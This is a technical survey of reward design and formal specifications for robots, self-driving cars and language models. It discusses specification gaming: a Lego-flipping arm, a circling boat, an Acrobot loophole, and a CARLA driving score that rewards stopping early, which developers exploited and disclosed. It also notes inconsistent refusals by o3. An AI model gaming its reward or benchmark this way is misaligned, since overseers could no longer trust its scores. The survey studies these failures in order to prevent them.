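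In Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's second test, a simulated drone had to come within 5 cm of a goal in 5 seconds while turning no faster than 5° per second. The simulation ran at 200 steps per second, so each 100-step window lasted half a second, a tenth of the time the rule allows. A drone on course to arrive after 4 seconds would meet the deadline but score badly for most of the flight. They report faster learning and a higher final reward than with a hand-made formula. But they measured each policy by its own reward, rescaled to a common range, so the comparison doesn't show which drone flew better.

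Using windows also allows compensation over time again, because the learner adds up its rewards. Under "always", a wide margin in one window can make up for a breach in another. Under "eventually", the robot earns more reward for each step it spends at its target, which encourages it to stay there.

### Reward machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. A reward machine divides a task into stages and rewards the learner for moving between them. For example, if the hospital robot has to take medicine from the pharmacy to a ward, collecting the medicine and delivering it could be separate stages.

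| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing collected | reaches the pharmacy | carrying medicine | 1 |
| Carrying medicine | reaches the ward | delivered | 10 |
| Delivered | none | run ends | none |

The learner receives the current stage along with its sensor readings. The stage contains everything about the past that matters for the reward, so the Markov property holds again. The robot also can't earn the pharmacy reward twice, because no event returns it to the first stage.

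Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use STL formulas as the events. In one test, an agent on a grid had to pick up a key and then open a door. The original reward was given only for opening the door, while the machine also rewarded picking up the key. On a 12 × 12 grid, the average score over five training runs was 0.98 with the machine and 0.20 without it, and the average run took 27 steps instead of 926. On a 7 × 7 grid, the score was 0.97 with or without the machine. The agent also did badly with the original reward on the smallest grid, 6 × 6, so grid size doesn't fully explain the difference.

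In the second test, a cart had to visit region A, then move to region B and stay there, while balancing a pole. It earned 1 point per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. In some training runs, the cart learned to stay near A and collected about 800 points, although going on to B would have earned about 3,000. The reward did favour the intended behaviour, so this is not gaming in the usual sense. The learner never found that behaviour, and the steady reward near A discouraged exploration.

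Gómez Ruiz and colleagues added a second reward machine that ends the run if the cart stays on A's side of the track for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. Under this rule the run can't end before step 400, so in a run of 500 steps a stuck cart loses at most about 200 points. That loss was evidently enough, since all ten training runs then reached about 3,000 points. But the fix works only because the designers had already seen the failure and could describe it in a formula.

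### Progress bonuses and potentials

Rewarding progress can also make the wrong behaviour earn the most reward. Suppose the hospital robot travels round a square of corridors whose four corners are 3, 2, 1 and 2 m from the ward. It earns 1 point each time it gets a metre closer and loses nothing for moving away. Delivering the medicine earns 3 points and ends the run. Each reward is worth 0.9 times as much as the same reward one step earlier (γ = 0.9).

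If the robot goes straight to the ward, it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × (1 + 3) = 5.14. If it circles forever, it earns 1.9 on the first lap, and each later lap is worth 0.9⁴ times the one before. The total is 1.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9⁴), or about 5.52, so the robot earns more by never delivering anything.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which could measure closeness to the ward. Adalat and Belardinelli give the formula for the bonus when the system moves from state s to state s′:

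F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem says that adding this bonus to any reward leaves the best policy unchanged. To see why, write out the first bonuses of a run with their discounts:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. After T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In an endless run with bounded potentials, the first term approaches 0. In a run that ends, the designer has to set the final state's potential to 0. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends on where the run started, not on what the robot did, so it can't change which policy is best.

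Let the robot's potential be 3 minus the distance in metres, and 0 once it has delivered the medicine. The table shows one lap by the robot.

| Move | Simple bonus | Potential-based bonus | The same, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m to 2 m | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 m to 1 m | 1 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 1 m to 2 m | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 | −0.891 |
| 2 m to 3 m | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.729 |

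The last column adds up to 0, so circling earns nothing. The direct route earns 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, the same as it would earn without any bonus.

The theorem doesn't help if the underlying reward is wrong. If the hospital rewards deliveries and its camera misses people on one route, the highest-reward policy may be to take that route, and potential-based bonuses won't change that. The theorem also doesn't cover which policy a learner will reach in a limited amount of training. The bonus is meant to change that, but a badly chosen potential can slow learning down.

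### The Lego block and the boat

The robot arm that flipped a Lego block and the boat that circled for points failed for different reasons. The arm's reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm wasn't touching the block. If the red and blue blocks are equally tall, the bottom face of a flipped red block is exactly as high as that of a stacked one, so no height limit could have distinguished the two.

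Writing this requirement in temporal logic would not have helped. The rule "eventually the red block's bottom face is one block high" has the same flaw, and its robustness would reward the same flip. A potential-based bonus would not have helped either, because the fault lay in the underlying reward. Krakovna and colleagues list two missing conditions: the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. Suppose the blocks are 4 cm tall and the arm flips the red one 10 cm to the side of the blue one, with half a centimetre of tolerance. The new conditions have margins of −4 and −9.5 cm, so the combined score is −9.5 and the flip fails. A specification would have prevented this failure only if it had included these conditions, and Krakovna and colleagues note that it is easy to miss one.

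The boat's designers knew what they wanted, but the extra reward they gave for hitting green blocks caused trouble. Krakovna and colleagues explain that such rewards can change the best policy if they aren't potential-based, and that this one made going in circles the best policy.

A formal specification would probably have prevented the boat's circling. The robustness of "eventually cross the finish line" doesn't depend on the green blocks, so a circling boat scores as badly as any other boat that never finishes. If the boat then learned too slowly, the designers could have used its progress along the course as a potential, or built a reward machine that rewards each block only once. But they would still have had to choose the right rule, because "always hit a green block within the next 5 seconds" is also a valid formula, and a circling boat could satisfy it better than a racing one.

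### A potential with priorities

Hierarchical potential-based reward shaping (HPRS) builds a potential from rules in three classes, called safety, target and comfort. Each rule gets a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the system is keeping it. The method multiplies the score of each rule by the scores of all rules in more important classes. With one rule in each class, the potential is

Φ = S + S × T + S × T × C

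For the hospital robot, S could be the distance rule, T the robot's progress towards the ward and C smooth steering. If the robot is at a safe distance from people, halfway to the ward and steering smoothly, the potential is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. If it is steering badly (C = 0), the potential falls to 1.5. If it is dangerously close to someone (S = 0), the potential is 0 however well it does on the other rules.

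Comfort can outweigh progress toward the target. A robot that is halfway to the ward and steering smoothly has a potential of 2, while one that is 90% of the way there but steering badly has a potential of 1.9.

HPRS adds the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a base reward that is given only for being at the target. A safety breach ends the run. The bonus doesn't change which policy is best, by the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. Comfort isn't in the base reward, so the comfort rules can help a learner find a smooth route but can't make it better than an equally fast jerky one.

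The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and the base reward gives 1 point for each step the robot spends at the ward. A safe route takes 50 steps and earns 50 points. A shortcut takes 30 steps and earns 70, but in one run out of five the robot hits someone on the way and earns nothing. The shortcut averages 0.8 × 70 = 56 points, so it is the better policy under this reward, even though safety comes first in the potential. The hospital would have to add a large enough collision penalty to the base reward to make the safe route better.

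### Reward monitors

Adalat and Belardinelli compute a rule's score during the run. Their quantitative reward monitor is a small program that stores running minimums and maximums. For "eventually at the ward", it stores the highest closeness to the ward so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. At every step, the learner receives that number times a chosen weight as its reward. It also receives the monitor's internal state, which restores the Markov property. The monitor's size grows only in proportion to the formula's length.

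Once the system breaks a safety rule, the monitor gives a fixed reward, zero or negative, for the rest of the run, so progress on other rules can't compensate for the breach. But if the run continues, further violations don't lower the reward. A robot that has already brushed against one visitor would get the same reward whether or not it ran into another.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared their monitors with pass-fail monitors and hand-made rewards in 12 simulated environments. They scored each agent on how much of the task it completed, averaged over training, and the agent never saw this score. The table shows five of the results.

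| Environment | Hand-made reward | Pass-fail monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing an arm up) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Frozen Lake (a grid) | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Conveyor Belt (a grid) | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

The quantitative monitor did better than the pass-fail monitor in 11 of the 12 environments, but the hand-made reward did best in most of them. This may be partly because some hand-made rewards used information the monitors did not have.

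The quantitative scores helped less on grids. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that a simple distance to the goal ignores obstacles, so it can attract the agent to dead ends near the goal. The hospital robot would face the same problem in a room that shares a wall with the ward but has no door to it.

The Acrobot rule contains another possible loophole. The task is to swing the tip of an arm up to a target height, which ends the run. The monitor gives up to 50 points per step for the greatest height so far, minus 1 point per step to encourage speed. An arm that has reached 90% of the target height therefore gets 45 − 1 = 44 points at every later step, even if it hangs still. Reaching the target gives the full 50 points, but only once. With these values, the arm scores more by stopping just short, and the 1-point penalty is far too small to change that. Adalat and Belardinelli don't report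 this behaviour, and their average of 94.8% is not enough to tell whether it occurred. Rewarding only increases in the greatest height would remove the incentive.

### Tubes

*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* uses a separate program to turn the rule into a spatiotemporal tube before training, so robustness doesn't have to be computed during training. The tube is a region that moves and changes shape over time, and any system that stays inside it from start to finish satisfies the rule. In the round version, the reward at each step is proportional to the tube's radius minus the system's distance from the tube's centre. The learner's only inputs are its state and the time.

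*Tractable Reinforcement Learning* reports simulations of a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a spacecraft. Computing the tubes took one second to one minute, and training took 15 minutes to an hour. The learned controllers also respected limits on motor force, while an existing method based on the same tubes exceeded those limits for the spacecraft.

In the cart-pole test, the cart briefly left the tube between seconds 10 and 12, when it was supposed to be in its first target region. The researchers' controller steered it back, which they present as an advantage because controllers that require the system to stay inside the tube can fail completely after a small exit. They concede that even a brief exit could cause a collision where safety is critical.

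The reward permits such exits because it is summed over time. Suppose the tube has a radius of 1 m and a run lasts ten steps. A robot that follows the centre for nine steps and is then 1 m outside for one step earns 9 − 1 = 8. A robot that stays halfway between the centre and the edge for all ten steps earns only 5, although it never leaves the tube. The box-shaped version also adds up the margins for different quantities, so a well-balanced pole can make up for a cart in the wrong place. These trade-offs matter only when the system can't follow the centre all the way, for example because its motors are too weak. If it can, doing so earns the most and is also safe.

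### Keeping robustness for evaluation

Bozkurt and colleagues use robustness only to evaluate finished policies. They don't use it as a reward, partly because it depends on history. They also reject maximising its average, which can favour policies like the erratic one in the previous section.

Their alternative is a reward machine with timers. Suppose the robot has to return to its base within 30 steps of each visit to a ward. Each visit adds an entry to a list and starts that entry's timer at zero. The entry counts as a success if the robot returns in time and as a failure if it doesn't. The learner sees the list, which is usually much shorter than the full history. In the experiments, the list could hold 50 entries, and the method treated any further ones as failures.

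The reward still gives some credit for margin. Bozkurt and colleagues treat each measurement as slightly uncertain, so a system near a limit gets partial credit. In their example, the system has to be between 3 and 5. At 3.1 it counts as inside with a probability of 0.6, and from 3.5 to 4.5 with a probability of 1. A margin above 0.5 earns nothing more, much like the caps in the previous section.

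They prove that a policy which earns the highest possible total, 1, keeps the rule with certainty. Totals below 1 are harder to interpret, because the reward is divided among separate obligations. Suppose a task has two obligations with equal shares. A policy that always meets the first and never meets the second earns about 0.5, though it breaks the rule in every run. A policy that meets both in 40% of runs and neither in the rest earns about 0.4, so it scores lower than the policy that never keeps the rule.

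The experiments used five simulated environments, from a cart-pole to a robotic hand. In each, one measured position had to go above 3 and later below −3 without leaving the range from −6 to 6. In the harder version, it also had to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each target visit. The comparison methods used robustness as the reward at every step, along with either a record of past measurements or a network with its own memory.

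On the easier version, the reward machine quickly reached a success rate of 100%, and the other methods matched it in only one environment. On the harder version, the reward machine was still at or near the best possible success rate, while the other methods did much worse. It also achieved higher robustness than the other methods, although only they were trained on robustness. A variant without partial credit for margins succeeded about as often but usually with smaller margins. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the other methods also had to learn from a score added up over time, which has the problems already described.

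The papers on these methods report few failures. They describe the cart that stayed near region A, the misleading distances on grids and the brief exit from the tube, but no system that exploited a loophole in its specification as the Lego arm exploited its reward. This is weak evidence that such loopholes are rare, because most of the papers judge success by the specification itself or by quantities that appear in it. The Lego arm would also have passed if the researchers had tested it by checking the height of the red block's bottom face.

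## Traffic rules: priority orderings and penalty scores

A self-driving car follows many more rules than the hospital robot, and these rules often conflict. The car may have to cross a solid line to get round an obstacle, or brake hard to avoid a pedestrian. Designers can either rank the rules, so that a less important rule never outweighs a more important one, or give each violation a penalty and combine the penalties into a single score.

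### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues developed the ranked approach for the self-driving cars of the company nuTonomy. Their rulebook is a set of rules, each with its own violation score, and a priority ordering. The ordering can place one rule above another, give two rules the same rank, or leave them unranked relative to each other.

Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks by more than y does, x breaks some higher-priority rule by less. A worse score on one rule can therefore be offset only by a better score on a higher-priority rule.

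Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road. The car has three rules: don't harm people (scored by the kinetic energy transferred to them), stay in lane (scored by metres over the line) and brake gently (scored by deceleration above 3 m/s²). The harm rule ranks above the other two, which are not ranked against each other.

| Manoeuvre | Harm | Lane | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently | 2 kJ | 0 | 0 |
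| Brake hard | 0 | 0 | 4 m/s² |
| Swerve | 0 | 0.8 m | 0 |

Swerving is better than braking gently. It scores 0.8 m worse on the lane rule but better on harm, which has higher priority. No rule ranks above harm, so a better score on another rule can't make up for the 2 kJ from braking gently. Braking hard is better than braking gently for the same reason.

The rulebook doesn't rank swerving against braking hard. Swerving is worse on the lane rule, braking hard is worse on the gentle-braking rule, and the two tie on harm, the only rule that could outweigh either violation. Censi and colleagues leave such gaps on purpose, so that engineers can settle them later or let the planner choose freely. The car brakes hard if the engineers rank the lane rule above gentle braking, and swerves if they choose the opposite order.

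When all the rules are ranked in a single order with no ties, the highest-ranked rule on which two outcomes differ determines which outcome is better, and the rules below it don't matter. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words in the same way, by the first letter on which they differ.

Engineers can extend a rulebook by adding a priority between two rules, merging rules of equal rank into one, or adding a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a preference the rulebook already had. A country could therefore add local rules to an international rulebook without reversing its preferences, as long as the local rules rank below the existing ones.

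Doing better on a lower-ranked rule can't make up for a worse violation of a higher-ranked one, so no amount of comfort can offset 2 kJ of harm. But Censi and colleagues allow engineers to merge equally ranked rules by adding their weighted scores, and then a smaller violation of one rule can offset a larger violation of another.

### Scores for moments, people and whole trips

A rule such as "stay 1.5 m from pedestrians" applies at every moment and to every pedestrian, so its scores have to be aggregated before anyone can rank the rule against others. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues do this with three violation scores, each between 0 and 1, in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) and a longer paper, *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021). The first score covers one moment and one pedestrian, the second covers one pedestrian over the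 whole trip, and the third covers all pedestrians.

Suppose the score at each moment is the shortfall in clearance divided by 1.5 m, and each pedestrian's score is the highest of these. A car comes 0.3 m too close to one pedestrian and 0.6 m too close to another, so their scores are 0.2 and 0.4. The total could be the larger of the two, 0.4, or their average, 0.3.

If the total is the average, the car can improve it by driving past more people. Passing two more pedestrians with plenty of room would halve it to 0.15, although the first two were in just as much danger. If the total is the largest score, the car gains nothing this way, but after one pass at 0.6 m too close, it can pass everyone else just as closely without worsening its score. Xiao and colleagues allow a maximum, a sum or other formulas at each level, so the designer of each rule must choose.

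Unlike Censi and colleagues, they require any two rules to either share a rank or have a definite order. To compare two trips, they take each trip's largest violation score at the highest rank where either trip broke a rule. In one of their examples, lane keeping and the speed limit share a rank, and the two trips' largest scores are 0.1 and 0.4, so the trip with 0.1 is better. Taking the largest score avoids compensation within a rank but brings back shadowing, because only the worst violation at that rank counts.

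They also use this comparison to grade recorded trips. A trip passes if a computer search can't find a better one that the car could have driven, so a trip that breaks a rule can still pass if the car had no better option. In a simulated test, a car had to get past a parked vehicle with another car alongside and a pedestrian nearby. No trajectory kept every rule, because the required clearances grew with speed and the car also had to maintain a minimum speed. The best trajectory the computer found broke only the minimum-speed rule, with a penalty score of 0.539. A hand-drawn trajectory also broke only this rule, but it failed because its score was worse, at 0.682.

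### What a ranking leaves open

A priority ordering is only as reliable as the violation scores it ranks. Censi and colleagues suggest that a car can safely learn some details from local data, such as how much room drivers usually leave around obstacles. They say even malicious data can't compromise safety, because the safety rules rank higher. This assumes the safety scores are right. If the harm score misses people in a camera's blind spot, the ordering still ranks that faulty score above all the others.

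The ranking can also make a small difference decisive, because lower rules count only when all the higher ones tie. Suppose clearance is the top rule, and two manoeuvres come 0.200 m and 0.201 m too close to a cyclist. The first ranks higher, even if it also crosses a solid line, breaks the speed limit and throws the passengers forward. Xiao and colleagues note that ties are very unlikely with continuous scores, and that their pass-fail test would fail a trip if the computer found one that was only slightly better. They suggest adding a "provisional pass" that leads to further investigation.

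Ties at zero are the most useful. When several manoeuvres keep the top rule, each has a violation score of 0, so the lower rules decide between them. With signed robustness scores, the lower rules would not get used here, because a car that passed a cyclist with 3.1 m to spare would always rank above one with 3.0 m to spare, however badly it broke the lower rules.

Designers could create more ties by treating nearly equal scores as equal, but a simple tolerance can make the ranking circular. Suppose differences of up to 5 cm count as ties, three manoeuvres come 20, 24 and 28 cm too close, and closer passes give a smoother ride. The 28 cm manoeuvre beats the 24 cm one on comfort, and the 24 cm one beats the 20 cm one on comfort, but the 20 cm one beats the 28 cm one on clearance. Rounding every score to the nearest 5 cm prevents this, but a difference of 2 mm can still decide the result if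 it crosses a rounding boundary.

Another example from Censi and colleagues has two collision rules. The higher-priority rule scores collisions where the car is at fault, and the lower one scores collisions that others cause. With this ordering, a car that can't avoid a collision hits an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into oncoming traffic. Taken literally, though, the ordering also requires the car to accept a severe crash that is someone else's fault to avoid a scratch that is its own fault.

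The definition also compares known outcomes, but a car has to act before it knows what will happen. If it ranks its options by expected harm, staying parked always ranks best, because every trip carries some risk. The designers could treat risks below some level as zero, but they would have to choose that level.

A ranking can also leave out the purpose of the trip, as with the hospital robot that parks in the basement. Xiao and colleagues repeated the parked-vehicle test with a controller that could see only 20 m ahead. The car stopped behind the parked vehicle and stayed there because lane keeping ranked above minimum speed. To compare this controller with the other one, they moved the parked vehicle slightly to the side. They say a "reach goal" rule would have made the move unnecessary.

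### A planner that approximates a ranking

Enforcing a strict ranking usually means solving a separate planning problem for each rank, which can take too long in a moving car. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) instead solves one problem with very different weights for each tier of rules. The tiers are safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency. The planner squares the worst violation in each tier and multiplies the result by 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1, respectively. The car makes a new plan ten times a second.

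The weights set how much violation of one rule counts the same as a violation of another. Going 1 cm past the planner's road-edge limit for one step adds a penalty of 10⁸ × 0.01² = 10,000, as much as exceeding the speed limit by about 0.32 m/s. Braking as hard as the planner allows, 2 m/s² above the comfortable limit, adds 100 × 2² = 400, the same as going 2 mm past the edge. The planner can therefore accept a safety violation for the sake of comfort, but only a tiny one. Hajieghrary and colleagues say that their weights favour the higher tiers without guaranteeing priority.

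Squaring also makes the penalty tiny for small violations and increasingly steep for large ones. For a car already 20 cm past the limit, one more millimetre adds about 40,000 to the penalty, a hundred times the penalty for the hardest braking. So when a car is already far past the limit, a millimetre outweighs any amount of braking, just as it does under a strict ranking.

The tiers did help in tests on 150 simulated scenarios built from recorded traffic. Across 16 safety and traffic rules, the planner's average compliance was 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers. The gap grew to 0.91 points when all four tiers had equal weights, and to 1.03 points when those weights were all as high as the safety weight. The improvement therefore came from the ordering, not just from stricter penalties. However, the improvement is small, and the 0.04 estimate is uncertain by up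 to about a point.

### Compliance percentages

Hajieghrary and colleagues calculate a rule's compliance percentage by counting the steps at which the rule applied and the car broke it, dividing by the total number of steps in the scenario, and subtracting the result from 100%. The table shows some of these percentages for their planner and for a replay of the human driving.

| Rule | Human replay | Planner |
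|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| Vehicle collision avoidance | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Road edge | 100.0% | 97.1% |
| Speed limit | 99.5% | 97.3% |
| Following distance | 85.9% | 88.5% |
| Clearance at the sides | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| Staying near the recorded route | 100% | 90.5% |

Dividing by all the steps inflates the compliance scores of rules that seldom apply. In a typical scenario of 187 steps, a car that drives through its only stop sign and breaks the rule for 10 steps still has a compliance of 177 ÷ 187, or 94.7%. Dividing by the steps at which the rule applied would give 0%. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that a rarely applicable rule "scores high almost automatically". They argue that the percentages are still useful for comparing two drivers in the same scenario, because each rule applies about equally often to both.

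The human drivers' 55% for side clearance means the rule flagged 45% of their steps, and the following-distance rule flagged 14%. Strict limits are a more likely cause of such figures than dividing by all the steps, which can only raise a compliance percentage but is the main explanation Hajieghrary and colleagues give. The side-clearance rule requires 1.25 m, and the following-distance rule flags any gap shorter than 2.5 seconds. The collision-avoidance rule flags a car for coming within about 0.6 m of another vehicle, so the human drivers' 98% does not mean they were crashing 2% of the time.

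Averaging the percentages lets gains on some rules offset losses on others, which the tiers were meant to limit. The planner scored 2.9 points worse than the human drivers on staying off surfaces beyond the road edge and 2.3 points worse on speed. But it scored 2.6 points better on following distance and 1.9 points better on side clearance, so the overall gap almost disappeared. Hajieghrary and colleagues report the safety losses separately and warn that similar averages don't mean equal performance on every rule. They also note that a replay can't react to other cars, which may explain some of the planner's gains.

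Two of the 25 rules measure how closely the car follows the recorded human's path. The replay scores 100% on these by definition, so a planner can raise its score on them by copying the recording, even when another route is just as safe. When the average includes these two rules, the planner did clearly worse than the replay in 44 scenarios and clearly better in 32. On the 16 safety and traffic rules alone, it did worse in 30 and better in 34.

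Hajieghrary and colleagues point out that leaving out the path rules could let a planner look safe by hardly moving. They propose adding a term for progress along the assigned route. The CARLA driving simulator has long rewarded progress in its main score, but the way it combined progress with penalties gave weak drivers a reason to stop.

### The CARLA driving score

CARLA runs a public competition, the Leaderboard, in which driving programs follow routes through simulated towns. Until a recent revision, the driving score was the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor started at 1, and every violation reduced it. Hitting a pedestrian multiplied it by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6, hitting a fixed object by 0.65 and running a red light by 0.7.

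Suppose a car would hit another vehicle at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of a route. If it finishes the route, it scores 1 × 0.6⁵ = 0.078. If it stops for good after the second collision, it scores 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144, nearly twice as much. Each kilometre adds the same amount of progress, but each collision cuts the car's whole score by 40%.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when stopping pays. Let L be the route length in kilometres, x the fraction the car completes, and I the penalty factor for an average kilometre. If violations occur at a steady rate, the factor after xL kilometres is I raised to the power xL, so the score out of 100 is roughly

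100 × x × I^(xL)

The slope of this expression with respect to x is

100 × I^(xL) × (1 + xL × ln I)

Since ln I is negative, the slope is positive at first and reaches zero when the car has driven xL = −1 ÷ ln I kilometres. Beyond that point, driving further lowers the score. The best stopping distance thus depends on how badly the car drives and not on the length of the route. Stopping early pays whenever the route is longer than this distance, that is, when

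I < e^(−1/L)

Zimmerlin and colleagues used an average route length of 10.3 km, for which the limit is 0.907. If vehicle collisions are the only violations, a car that has more than one every 5.3 km or so scores higher by stopping early. Their own program had an estimated I of 0.43, so its best stopping point was after 1.18 km, or 11.5% of the route.

The argument proves that the incentive exists, but the exact threshold depends on assuming that collisions happen at a steady rate. Under that assumption, stopping early scores higher than finishing once a car would have about two vehicle collisions per route. If collisions happen at random, some runs have fewer than average and earn high scores, which raises the average score for finishing. When the random collisions are independent, the threshold rises to an average of 2.5 per route.

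### What happened when a car stopped early

Zimmerlin and colleagues tested this on TransFuser++, a driving program that learns by imitating an expert program. They ran it on CARLA's 20 long validation routes, with and without an instruction to stop after about a kilometre. One version of the program had training data that included the town where the routes are.

| Version | Route completed | Penalty factor | Driving score |
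|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the town, drives on | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Trained on the town, stops early | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| New to the town, drives on | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| New to the town, stops early | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

The instruction multiplied the score by about five in the first version and three and a half in the second, without improving the driving. The score of 5.10 is fairly close to the formula's prediction of 4.2. Without the instruction, the expert program completed 92% of the distance and scored 40.2. It committed so few violations that stopping would not have raised its score.

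In the 2024 CARLA competition, Zimmerlin and colleagues set their program's target speed to zero after 1.5 km, and it came second among the programs that drove from sensor data. They disclosed this and called the incentive counterproductive. They also concluded that all the good entries must have stopped early, deliberately or not, because none completed more than 18.1% of the distance. For the other entries this is only an inference, since low completion could also mean that a car got stuck or crashed and couldn't continue.

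TransFuser++'s developers found the loophole with calculus and added the stop by hand. The model learned by copying an expert, and the driving score played no part in that training. A system trained directly on the driving score would also be rewarded for stopping, but these results don't show whether it would learn to stop.

### The revised formula

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed replacing the accumulated penalty with one based on how often violations occur. A car's rate of violations doesn't grow just because it drives further, so at a steady rate the score rises in proportion to the distance completed. CARLA chose a different solution for version 2.1 of the Leaderboard. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, give the new penalty factor as

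1 ÷ (1 + weighted number of violations)

The weight is 1 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.6 for a fixed object. The factor still multiplies the share of the route completed. The table shows what the car with five collisions would score if it stopped just after each collision.

| Stops after | Collisions | Old score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.120 | 0.118 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.144 | 0.167 |
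| 60% | 3 | 0.130 | 0.194 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.104 | 0.211 |
| 100% | 5 | 0.078 | 0.222 |

Under the revised formula, a car that commits violations at any steady rate scores highest by finishing the route. If it would collect a weighted violation total of c over the whole route, its score after completing a fraction x is x ÷ (1 + cx). This score rises with x because its slope, 1 ÷ (1 + cx)², is always positive.

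Real hazards don't come at a steady rate, however. Suppose a car has driven 80% of a route without a violation and detects that it will hit another vehicle if it continues. Stopping scores 0.8 under either formula. Finishing with one collision scores 0.6 under the old formula and 1 ÷ 1.7 = 0.588 under the new one. If the collision is uncertain, stopping gives the higher expected score when the probability of a collision is above 50% under the old formula and about 49% under the new one, so the revision made almost no difference for a single late hazard. Stopping to avoid a likely collision is also often good driving, unlike stopping after 1.5 km regardless of traffic.

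The revision reduces the penalty for later collisions. Under the old formula, every vehicle collision removed 40% of the remaining score. Under the new one, the first removes 41%, but the sixth removes only 13%. A car that finishes the route with five collisions now scores 0.222, more than the 0.2 for a car that drives a fifth of the route perfectly and then stops. Under the old formula, the car with five collisions scored only 0.078, while the other car also scored 0.2. The new formula rewards finishing, but it also weakens the incentive to avoid another collision after several crashes.

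Koran and colleagues used the revised formula to test a collision detector they added to TransFuser++. They did not let any version stop early. A version they trained from scratch with the detector had the fewest collisions per kilometre, 1.58, but scored 4.88, while a version they only fine-tuned had 1.61 and scored 5.07. They attribute the lower score to violations other than collisions. Distance may also have contributed, since the version trained from scratch drove 111.5 km and had about 177 collisions, while the fine-tuned version drove 104.3 km and had about 168. The formula counts violations without dividing by distance, so driving further still lowers the penalty factor, even though it usually raises the product.

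### How benchmarks score now

Researchers currently use several versions of the score. Koran and colleagues report that the Leaderboard's official test server is inactive, so they run the public validation routes themselves with the revised formula. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) uses the rate-based score of Zimmerlin and colleagues on the same long routes and the official driving score on shorter ones. The rate-based score has harsher penalty factors, such as 0.12 instead of 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, which keeps its results in a similar range to the old ones. The table shows results for versions of TransFuser++ that had not trained on the test town.

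| Scoring method | Stops early | Route completed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old formula | no | 50.2% | 1.08 |
| Old formula | yes | 10.9% | 3.73 |
| Rate-based score | no | 50.2% | 2.12 |
| Revised formula | no | 39.3% | 4.44 |

The last row comes from separate runs by Koran and colleagues, in which the car completed less of the distance but got the highest score in the table. A reader who compared only the scores could think the car drove better, when the scoring formula had changed.

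Short routes largely remove the incentive to stop early, even with the old formula. Bench2Drive, a popular set of tests in CARLA, has 220 routes of about 150 m, each with one dangerous situation. A car that hit other vehicles at a steady rate would need about 13 such collisions per kilometre before stopping early raised its score. But a short route can't test whether a car drives safely for ten kilometres, and Koran and colleagues warn that such results are weak evidence of how a car would perform on long trips.

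Bench2Drive also reports a success rate, the share of routes with a perfect driving score. The two measures can rank planners differently. Gerstenecker and colleagues' planner has a driving score of 92.4 and a success rate of 83.8%, while an earlier planner, Think2Drive, has a slightly lower driving score (91.9) but a higher success rate (85.4%). Both gaps are within the variation between training runs of the newer planner.

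Other benchmarks mix priority with compensation. One planner that Hajieghrary and colleagues tested chooses its manoeuvres with a score modelled on that of nuPlan, another driving benchmark. This score adds up weighted terms for progress, comfort and speed, then multiplies the sum by gates for collisions and leaving the road. A closed gate sets the score to zero. Progress and comfort can therefore make up for speeding, but not for a crash or leaving the road.

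## Graded rules in language-model training

No instrument can measure how far an answer about explosives goes beyond what a company permits, the way a driving simulator can measure how far a car strayed over a line. Developers of language models therefore use other models to read each answer and score it against the written rules. OpenAI multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. Other developers write a rubric, have a judge mark each criterion, and add up the marks.

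### Safe-completions

OpenAI used to train its models either to answer a request in full or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how brittle this was, using two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. The o3 model answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

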